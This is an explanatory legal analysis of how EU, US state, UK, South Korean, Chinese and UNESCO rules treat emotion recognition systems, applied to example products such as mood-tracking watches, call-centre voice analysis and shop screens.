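Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, approved on 20 July 2026, a deployer must inform everyone exposed to emotion recognition, including children, in a way that suits the place and the people. The notice can use text, icons or speech, and must be accessible to people with disabilities.

The AI Act requires the deployer to say that an emotion recognition system is operating, but not why. A sign reading "This shop uses AI to recognise customers' emotions" could be enough. Data protection law also requires the deployer to explain the purpose, how long it keeps the data and what rights people have. The deployer can combine the two notices.

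The duty applies whether the system analyses people live or afterwards. A company that runs emotion software over last year's recordings must therefore inform the people in them, which may be impossible if it doesn't know who they are. The guidelines do not explain how a notice can come "at the latest at the time of the first interaction" when the recordings already exist. The safest reading is that the company should inform people before the analysis starts, and should not analyse the recordings if it cannot.

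The duty to inform people under Article 50(3) has two sizeable gaps. Police are exempt when the law allows them to use emotion recognition to detect, prevent or investigate crime, subject to safeguards. The duty also binds only deployers, and someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. Someone wearing smart glasses who asks an assistant whether the woman opposite seems annoyed would therefore not have to tell her.

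The Commission states explicitly that giving notice does not make a use of emotion recognition lawful. An employer cannot make a banned system lawful by announcing it, and a shop that posts a proper notice still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, national market surveillance authorities enforce the transparency duty, and the Commission's AI Office also enforces it for systems under its supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it when EU institutions are the deployers.

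### What high-risk status requires

A high-risk system is legal if it meets certain standards. Its provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the training data for bias, test the system, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

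Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an emotion recognition system can certify its own product only if it follows official technical standards that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise, an independent body has to assess the product. Most of these standards don't exist yet, so a small company that makes a mood-tracking watch may need an outside assessment that lawmakers expected many providers to avoid.

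Before using a high-risk system, some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A public hospital that used emotion recognition on patients would have to fill in the template, but a clothes shop generally would not.

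Providers can sometimes avoid high-risk status through what lawyers call the filter. It covers, for example, systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, but never systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as interests or likely behaviour. Scoring an individual's emotions would nearly always be profiling, so the filter should rarely help. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification allow for the filter, which is not quite consistent with its guidelines on notice, under which all emotion recognition is high-risk unless it is banned.

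### Seven products

The classifications below rely partly on Commission guidelines that are still in draft. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the draft appeared only on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but there was no sign of one by early December. The final guidelines on notice refer readers to the classification guidelines for what counts as emotion recognition, so the notice duty, which already applies, depends partly on a draft.

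| Product | Likely classification | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood | High-risk | Fairly high |
| Camera that detects a drowsy driver | Not emotion recognition | High |
| Car that infers anger to choose music | High-risk in a private car, banned in a company vehicle | Uncertain |
| App that detects pain | Not emotion recognition, but probably high-risk as a medical device | Fairly high |
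| Call centre that reads customers' voices | High-risk, callers must be told | Fairly high |
| Shop screen that reads passers-by's moods | High-risk, passers-by must be told | Uncertain |
| Hospital that tracks nurses' burnout from their voices | Banned | Fairly high |

The draft gives a mood-tracking smartwatch as an example of a high-risk system, even if only the wearer sees the results. The classification is less certain for a watch that reports only "stress", because the word is vague. A wearer who uses the watch privately is not a deployer, so perhaps nobody has to give notice, but the maker will still have the provider's duties. An employer that handed out the watches and collected the scores would break the ban.

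Drowsiness cameras are the clearest case of a system that falls outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, because a recital excludes systems that detect fatigue in drivers. Vehicle safety law instead regulates these cameras and the use of their data. A camera would fall within the definition if the carmaker also used its images to infer frustration.

No example in the draft covers a car that infers anger to choose music. The closest is a system that scores players' reactions to a game, which the European Commission considers high-risk. The car also infers an emotion from a face or voice, and its harmless purpose doesn't exempt it from the definition. It is unclear who would have to inform passengers. A private owner is not a deployer, and the carmaker may be one only if it keeps control over how the feature operates. If a delivery company bought the car, it would have to switch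 the feature off, because the driver's seat would be a workplace and choosing music is not a medical or safety reason.

A pain app such as PainChek detects a physical state, which the recital also excludes. It would become an emotion recognition system if it also used the face to report fear or grief. Even without that, the app could still be high-risk, because the Act separately gives that status to AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Medical software that informs treatment usually needs one. The maker would then have until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's duties.

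The draft also lists call-centre software that reads emotion in customers' voices as high-risk, whether or not it identifies the caller. But every call also includes an employee, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) cites the Commission's example of a banned use, which is tracking call-centre employees' anger with voice recognition. The company therefore has to separate the two voices and analyse only the customer's, because software that scored the whole conversation would almost inevitably score the employee too.

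A shop screen is harder to classify because the Act defines biometric data as a kind of personal data. If a screen that deletes each image at once processes no personal data, as in Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga's billboard example, neither the AI Act nor the GDPR would apply to it. The Commission's examples, however, suggest that the Act does apply, because they include cameras that screen a concert crowd for aggression by analysing individuals to judge the crowd as a whole. The shop screen is therefore probably high-risk. The shop must also make sure the screen doesn't score the assistants who walk past it all day. A screen that estimated only age and sex would not be high-risk, but the shop would normally still have to tell people about it.

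The **hospital that tracks nurses' burnout** would find it hard to use the medical exception, since the Commission's guidelines exclude burnout monitoring. Classing burnout as a form of fatigue may not help, because burnout usually also involves cynicism and distress, and software that detected those would be inferring emotions. Reporting only an average for each ward would probably not help either, for the same reason as with the concert crowd. The hospital could ask the nurses or, without breaching the AI Act's emotion rules, look for burnout in rotas, overtime and sick leave, because these are not biometric data.

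### Legal basis and health data under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to any emotion reading about an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to process the data needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. A market research firm can rely on its panel members' consent. A call centre would more likely claim a legitimate interest, and would then have to show that it needs the emotion readings and let callers object.

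Processing health data requires both a legal basis and an exception to the ban in Article 9. The best-known exception is explicit consent, which means that the person expressly agrees to the particular use, for example by signing a statement. Example Ltd's sentence "By activating your band, you agree" would not qualify, but its button marked "Turn on stress scores", placed under a clear explanation, probably would.

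Healthcare providers often don't need consent for this purpose, because another exception covers care by professionals bound by confidentiality. A nursing home can therefore check a resident with advanced dementia for pain even though the resident cannot consent, but the exception would not let it sell the resulting pain scores.

Emotions are not on Article 9's list of sensitive data, so whether the article covers an emotion reading often depends on whether the reading reveals something about health. A depression score clearly does, unlike a smile at an advertisement. The EU's Court of Justice has tended to read the list broadly. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner was covered because it could reveal their sexual orientation. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. By the same reasoning, months of low mood scores could well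 be health data even if the company never mentions depression. Whether a single stress score is health data remains open.

### Two definitions of biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR also protects biometric data, but only when they are used to identify a person uniquely. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that "allow or confirm" unique identification, and the AI Act's definition omits those words. A webcam recording scored only for smiles can therefore involve biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

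According to the Commission, the AI Act and the GDPR each use their own definition of biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this disregards recital 14 of the AI Act, under which the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If courts applied the GDPR's narrower definition to the AI Act, an employer could avoid the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work by using software that reads emotions but can't identify people.

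The Commission has the better argument, because lawmakers knew the GDPR's wording and left part of it out, and because the narrower reading would defeat much of the ban's purpose. But until the Court of Justice rules, a company facing a large fine will probably argue for the narrower reading.

A shop that reads customers' moods without identifying anyone may not need their explicit consent under the GDPR, even though the AI Act classes its emotion recognition system as high-risk. Customers therefore have weaker protection than the word "biometric" suggests.

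### The Budapest Bank decision

A Hungarian case shows how the GDPR can restrict emotion recognition without any special rule about emotions. Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of its customer service calls for keywords, pauses and the speakers' emotional state. The software ranked the calls so that supervisors could phone back dissatisfied customers, and the bank also used the results to monitor its staff. The bank told callers that it recorded them, but not that software would analyse their voices for emotion.

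In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000 at the time. The bank had relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and improving its service, but had not properly weighed this against the rights of the people on the calls. The bank's own assessment had identified a high risk, but the authority found that the bank had failed to inform callers adequately, given them no effective way to object, and not built data protection into the system.

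The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions as part of its voice analysis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it stressed that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately because they are in a subordinate position. The authority ruled against the bank even though it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than sensitive biometric data.

Under the AI Act, it would now be illegal for the bank to infer its employees' emotions from the same recordings. Inferring customers' emotions would count as high-risk, and the bank would have to tell customers it was doing so. It would also still need to pass the GDPR test that it failed in 2022.

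### When emotional targeting becomes illegal manipulation

The ban on emotion inference does not cover advertising, but the AI Act also bans two kinds of harmful influence, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists separately. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Neither ban requires biometric data, so both can apply to a system that infers mood from posts or scrolling.

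The conditions are strict. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system that uses manipulative techniques must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.

Loneliness by itself is not a listed vulnerability, though being in debt could fall under a person's economic situation. If an app showed casino advertisements late at night to a lonely user with no money problems, a regulator would have to show that the advertisements were manipulative or deceptive, and not just well timed. Gambling losses could easily be significant harm. The hardest part would be proving that the advertisements distorted the user's behaviour, because there is little evidence on mood targeting.

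The case against the company would be stronger if it had tested which messages broke down users' resistance, or if the advertisement had falsely said "your friends are all playing". An app that played cheerful music to sell shampoo to someone sad would almost certainly be legal, because buying unneeded shampoo is not significant harm. The Act's recitals also state that common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. However, a company can break either ban without intending to harm anyone.

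The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is easier to apply. Platforms may not use sensitive data, such as health data, to profile people for targeted advertisements, or show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. If a platform targeted teenagers who felt "worthless", as critics accused Facebook of doing, regulators would not have to prove manipulation or harm.

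### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think the AI Act bans too little. In a joint opinion on the original proposal, the EU's data protection authorities called inferring emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. EPIC also wants a ban. The Act's recitals give the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition as one reason for the workplace ban, and that basis is no stronger in shops. The usual answer is that customers, unlike employees, can walk away. That is a good reason for stricter rules at work, but it doesn't apply well to a commuter who has to pass a screen to reach the train.

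The exemption for text is probably the largest gap in the ban. An employer may not use a webcam to look for resentful employees, but the ban doesn't stop it from running all their messages through a general-purpose model to find them. The ban may therefore push employers towards messages, which often reveal more about how people feel than their faces do. The GDPR still applies to the messages, and an employer would struggle to justify searching them for resentment.

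The exemption for fatigue makes sense for safety, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that fatigue and emotion are hard to separate, since tiredness also produces expressions that can be mistaken for emotions. A company could sell a "fatigue monitor" for offices that flags people who look bored. Regulators would have to examine what the software was trained to detect rather than rely on the product's name.

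Companies can object that the rules burden useful products. The draft classifies a watch that shows the wearer's mood only to the wearer as high-risk, along with a police camera that flags aggressive people. The panel test of an advertisement would presumably be high-risk, like the game test. Osborne Clarke's lawyers warn that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect. The cost of an outside assessment could keep a small company's product off the market, while large companies can absorb that cost more easily.

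The objection is persuasive for panels, where consent works fairly well and group averages are reasonably accurate. It is weaker for the watch, because the high-risk duties would force its maker to test the mood score and publish the accuracy. Studies of smartwatches so far suggest that the result would surprise many wearers. The law could have required only this testing and publication for products whose readings stay with the user, and kept the full duties for systems that report on people to someone else.

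## Law and policy outside the European Union

Few laws outside the EU define emotion recognition. Whether a company may infer someone's mood usually depends on a law written for another purpose, such as protecting fingerprints or brain recordings. If a smartwatch measures its wearer's pulse and reports that the wearer is anxious, the legal protection for that inference in the United States depends mainly on the state where the wearer lives.

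### Illinois protects data that identify people

Illinois's 2008 *Biometric Information Privacy Act* requires private organisations to tell people in writing what biometric identifiers they are collecting, why and for how long, and to get a written release before collecting them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one, so companies take this law more seriously than most. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case.

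The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* sets out a closed list of identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Although a heartbeat can help to identify people, a pulse is not on the list, so the watch's maker needs no release, whatever it infers from the pulse.

Emotion software for faces is a harder case because it usually maps points on the face, which could count as a scan of face geometry. In February 2024, a federal court in Illinois let job applicants continue suing HireVue, which had analysed their faces in video interviews. Four months later, a federal appeals court in California ruled that the Illinois law did not cover Facebook's numerical descriptions of non-users' faces, because these could not identify anyone. An advertisement test that only scores smiles would probably fall outside the law under the California court's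 reasoning, but an Illinois judge might not agree.

The law also sets a weak standard for consent at work. An employer can make the written release a condition of employment, so an employee who refuses to sign may lose the job. The law does not cover information captured from patients in a healthcare setting.

### Privacy laws that cover inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts as personal information any inference that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including their psychological trends and attitudes. This definition does not depend on a list of signals. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to see such inferences, even those the business generated itself. If a business adds the label "anxious" to someone's profile, the label is therefore personal information, even if it is wrong.

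The law applies only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds, which Spivack and Victory (2025) list in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*: annual revenue above $25 million, data on 100,000 residents or households, or half of revenue from selling personal data. A start-up with 20,000 users could be exempt if it met neither revenue threshold.

Wearers can see, correct and delete their data and stop the company from selling it, but the company does not have to ask before inferring their mood. They can also limit the use of sensitive data, including health information, to what an average customer would expect. Someone who bought the watch for its stress score could not use this right to stop the scoring, but could stop the company from using the score to choose advertisements.

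California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, with some requirements phased in later, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that a business must assess the risks before it uses personal information to train emotion recognition, or uses automated tools to infer traits such as mental health from systematic observation of employees, applicants or students. The assessment may lead a company to reconsider, but it does not give the people observed the power to block the practice.

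Washington State gives the clearest protection to someone whose smartwatch logs their mood. Its My Health My Data Act, mostly in force since 2024, covers vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the person asked for, and separate signed authorisation to sell them. Because a pulse is a vital sign, the watch's maker could hardly argue that the mood log fell outside the law. The law doesn't protect employees, however, so it would not help a nurse whose hospital issued the watch.

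### Laws on neural data

Since 2024, several US states have added "neural data" to the information that their privacy laws protect most strongly, mainly in response to headbands and earphones that record brain activity. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four definitions and finds that each covers different data. The table applies these definitions to the watch and to an EEG headband that reports its wearer's mood.

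| State | In force | Main limit | Watch | Headband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Only data used, or meant to be used, for identification | No | Usually no |
| California | January 2025 | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information | Probably not | Yes |
| Montana | October 2025 | Excludes physical effects of nerve activity; binds only organisations that handle genetic data | No | Usually no |
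| Connecticut | July 2026 | Only the brain and spinal cord | No | Yes |

Smartwatch data is probably not neural data under California law, but there is some doubt because the state's definition includes the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. These nerves adjust the heartbeat, and Victory notes that using a smartwatch might technically produce neural data under some definitions. Lawyers Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin take the more usual view that the term excludes information inferred from signs such as heart rate or facial expressions. A watch's optical sensor measures blood, which supports their view. However, a maker that advertises heart rate variability as a way to observe the nervous system would be supporting the opposite view.

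The table also shows that two of these laws may not cover the product that inspired them. Colorado's definition requires identification, but a mood headband doesn't need to identify its wearer. Montana added its rules to a genetic privacy law and, perhaps by accident, kept that law's definition of the companies it covers, so a headband maker that doesn't handle genetic data may have no duties there.

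Another Colorado rule, which could matter more, generally requires companies to get consent before processing "sensitive data inferences", which include conclusions about mental health conditions. A company would need consent if its watch reported signs of an anxiety disorder, but might not if the watch reported only a passing mood. If the wearer withdraws consent, the company must delete the data, anonymise them permanently or make them inaccessible.

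In June 2026, Vermont became the fifth US state to classify neural data as sensitive, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* reports that the law takes effect in January 2028 and that only the attorney general can enforce it. More such laws may follow, since Cooley counted nine neural-data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026.

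Some campaigners want definitions of neural data to stay narrow. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) advises states not to protect data that biosensors infer from non-neural information. The foundation argues that such data are much less sensitive, and that each kind has its own companies ready to oppose regulation. The first four states to legislate all considered the broader approach and rejected it. The American Medical Association also opposes widening the definition, because it considers biosensor data a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

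This may well be right as political advice, because the narrow bills passed almost unanimously. The claim about sensitivity is less convincing, since a log of depression scores from voice software would be at least as revealing as most EEG readings from a consumer headband. Victory makes a similar point about combining heart rate, breathing, sweating and speech.

### California's ban at work

A California law signed on 30 September 2026 is the closest American counterpart to the EU's workplace ban. *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids public and private employers to use a surveillance tool with AI to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data from employees. The law gives no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

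The law bans employers from using the watch to track staff moods. It also covers written messages, because it defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect employees' communications. An employer that searched those messages for signs of resentment would probably break this law, although the EU's ban exempts text.

In other respects the California law is weaker. It protects employees but not job applicants, whom the EU ban also covers. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and the law does not specify whether scoring one worker a hundred times is one violation or a hundred. If each worker counted as one violation, scoring 200 people would cost an employer at most $100,000 in penalties, although courts can add punitive damages and legal costs.

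The safety exception is also ambiguous. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version allowed surveillance tools for safety only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. Under the looser final text, the ban does not prevent an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety". A bus company could argue that this allows it to monitor drivers for anger. The versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators also removed an explicit right for employees to sue and a ban on inferences from the way people walk.

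Illinois's restriction on therapists who use AI to detect emotions is the other notable state rule that names the inference itself.

### The federal gap

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive handling of neural data, but must apply those tests case by case and cannot regulate medical devices. The FTC can use the same powers against a smartwatch company that breaks its promises about mood data, as it did against BetterHelp and General Motors over other kinds of data. These powers are much less useful against a company that truthfully discloses an intrusive practice in a long privacy policy.

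The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), known as the MIND Act, is a bill that would order the FTC to study mainly neural data and report within a year. It also covers "other related data" that can reveal mental states, such as heart rate variability, voice analysis, eye tracking and facial expression recognition. A watch that infers emotion from heart rate variability would fall within its scope. The FTC would have to recommend which uses to forbid even with consent, and examine uses in employment, insurance and advertising, as well as what happens to data when a company goes bankrupt.

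Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would not itself restrict any company. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Britain

In October 2022, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis, particularly because of the risk of discrimination. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the ICO had seen none that satisfied data protection law. The warning created no new rule. Network Rail's camera trials began at about the same time.

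The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published detailed biometric guidance in February 2024, but it covers systems that recognise people, so emotion software is largely left to general principles. In its June 2025 strategy for AI and biometrics, the ICO promised to set a high bar for the lawful use of AI that infers emotions, intentions or other subjective traits from people's bodies or behaviour. Organisations could still use such systems, but they would need good evidence that the systems worked, because inaccurate and unnecessary processing already violates British law.

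Britain kept the GDPR's definitions when it left the EU. A mood inferred from a watch's data therefore needs stronger protection if it reveals something about the wearer's health, but an image of a face that software analyses only for emotion does not count as sensitive biometric data.

British data protection law does not cover readings that do not identify anyone, but the ICO regards people as identifiable if an organisation can distinguish them from others, even if it never learns their names. In a 2019 case about police cameras in South Wales, the High Court held that scanning passers-by involved their personal data even though the system almost immediately deleted the faces it did not match. That system was built to recognise people, so the case does not settle the matter for a shop screen that scores moods. The screen probably processes personal data while it analyses each face, so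 the shop needs a lawful basis and a notice. The daily total it keeps afterwards is not personal data if nobody can trace it to individuals.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers, by regulation, to add to the kinds of data the law treats as sensitive. They could therefore protect neural data, or perhaps emotion data, without another Act of Parliament.

### South Korea and China

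South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has no general rule on emotion recognition and no list of banned uses. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, and on the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations. Software that scores job applicants' faces could count as high-impact because it influences hiring, but a shop screen that scores customers' faces probably would not. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

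South Korean privacy law classifies biometric data by its purpose. The privacy regulator's guidelines recognise that companies process face and voice data to infer traits such as age or emotion, but biometric data is legally sensitive only when it is used to recognise a particular person. A mood inferred from a watch's readings is therefore ordinary personal data unless it reveals something about health, in which case it requires separate consent.

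China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric identification and health data, among others, as sensitive and requires separate consent to process them. More relevant to shops and stations is its rule that cameras in public places must be necessary for public security, and that their operators may use the images for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. A 2021 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court also treats unlawful facial "analysis" in places such as shopping centres as an infringement of personal rights, and "analysis" could include scoring expressions. The facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 define the technology by its use to establish identity, so they would not cover a system that inferred only mood.

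The public security purpose gives the police wide discretion. In 2021, the British free-expression organisation Article 19 identified 27 Chinese companies that offered emotion recognition for policing, schools or driving.

China has also considered making emotion inference compulsory. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene in extreme cases. The rules are meant to prevent addiction and suicide, but providers could comply only by monitoring users' emotions continuously, and a privacy clause in the draft would not remove the resulting record.

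### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which treats brain recordings as especially sensitive. It is broader than most American state laws because it also addresses other biometric data, such as eye movements, that can be used to infer mental states. Pulse readings from a watch fit that description when the maker uses them to report anxiety.

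The recommendation calls for explicit consent and transparency. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and against non-medical use on children, whose brains are still developing.

The UNESCO recommendation is not binding. Member states must put it before their own authorities, usually within a year, but need not turn it into law. The United States, home to many wearable and neurotechnology companies, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The recommendation could still influence courts and legislators. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, which suggests that law in this field can change quickly.

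### What companies rule out for themselves

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotions, along with traits such as age and gender. New customers were barred from the feature immediately, and existing customers lost access a year later. Microsoft said that scientists did not agree on a definition of emotion, that inferences from faces did not generalize well across regions and groups of people, and that the technology raised privacy concerns. It kept the capability for Seeing AI, its app that describes people and surroundings to blind users.

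HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said that the visual analysis added little to what it could learn from applicants' words, which it continued to analyse. The change helped applicants who disliked being scored, but perhaps less than the announcement suggested.

Not all competitors followed. Amazon's image-analysis service, which Network Rail used, has continued to return labels such as "happy", "angry" and "fear". Amazon warns customers in its documentation that these labels describe the appearance of a face and that they should not use them to determine how someone feels, but nothing in the labels prevents this. Google's image service has also offered likelihoods for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

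Usage policies for general-purpose models now borrow from the AI Act. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit inferring people's emotions in workplaces and education unless this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. The clause covers more than biometric data, so on its face it also forbids employers from searching staff messages for resentment. It applies even in countries without such a law, but does not prohibit companies from inferring emotions outside work and education.

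These policies can spread faster than legislation, but a provider can change them at any time, and employees have no contract with the provider that would let them enforce the rules. Violations are also hard to detect, because a request to "summarise the tone of this meeting" looks much the same whether it comes from a novelist or a manager preparing redundancies. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer never receives the request.

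### Regulating the signal, the inference or the use

A law can restrict the signals a company collects, the conclusions it draws from them, or how anyone uses those signals or conclusions. Most laws combine these approaches. The table shows how each would work on its own.

| Situation | Signal rule for brain and biometric data | Emotion inference rule | Harmful use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer searches messages for resentful staff | No effect | Applies | Applies if it covers the resulting job decisions |
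| An app shows casino advertisements at 2 a.m. without labelling anyone lonely | No effect | No effect | Applies if it covers exploiting vulnerable users |
| Thieves copy a wristband maker's pulse recordings | Can require security and deletion beforehand | Little effect | Too late to prevent the theft |
| A patient wants a therapist to see a mood score | Usually allows it with consent | May forbid it, as in Illinois | Allows it |

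Rules on signals are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a headband records brain activity without knowing what the software is used to infer. They also cover inferences nobody has thought of yet, which protects people whose recordings will still exist when better models are developed. However, a company that cannot record EEG can try using voice, typing or facial data instead. Legislators could add more signals, but as Victory points out, even moving a computer mouse involves the nervous system, so a definition wide enough to prevent such substitution would cover almost everything people do.

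Rules on inferences address what people object to, and they apply to any kind of data. Violations are hard to prove, however, because the inferences are made inside software that outsiders rarely see, and a vendor can rename "boredom" as "low engagement". California avoids part of this problem by covering inferred characteristics in general, but it mostly gives people a right to see the inferences and object afterwards. A strict ban on inference also covers conversations and tools that people want.

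The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an essay by José Muñoz, argues for regulating how brain data is used, so that researchers can keep sharing it. Its main example is Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator who bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He could not get his own recordings without a paid licence, while the privacy policy let the company keep them and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2023. Muñoz had contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, so he is not neutral, but the case partly supports his argument, because much of the complaint was about what the company could do with the recordings later, and that part would have been just as strong if they had come from a pulse sensor.

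Rules on how companies use emotional inferences work only if someone notices a violation. A driver whose insurance rises, or an applicant who hears nothing after an interview, will seldom learn that a mood score played a part. Regulators would need to require companies to record where they send inferences and to tell people when one affects a decision. They would also need to limit storage, because a ban on misuse does little to protect someone whose mood log is already for sale. The EU's rules for drowsiness cameras combine these protections better than any of the American laws, by restricting what the data can be used for and requiring its immediate deletion. A law could treat watches in much the same way, but let wearers choose to store their own history on the watch.
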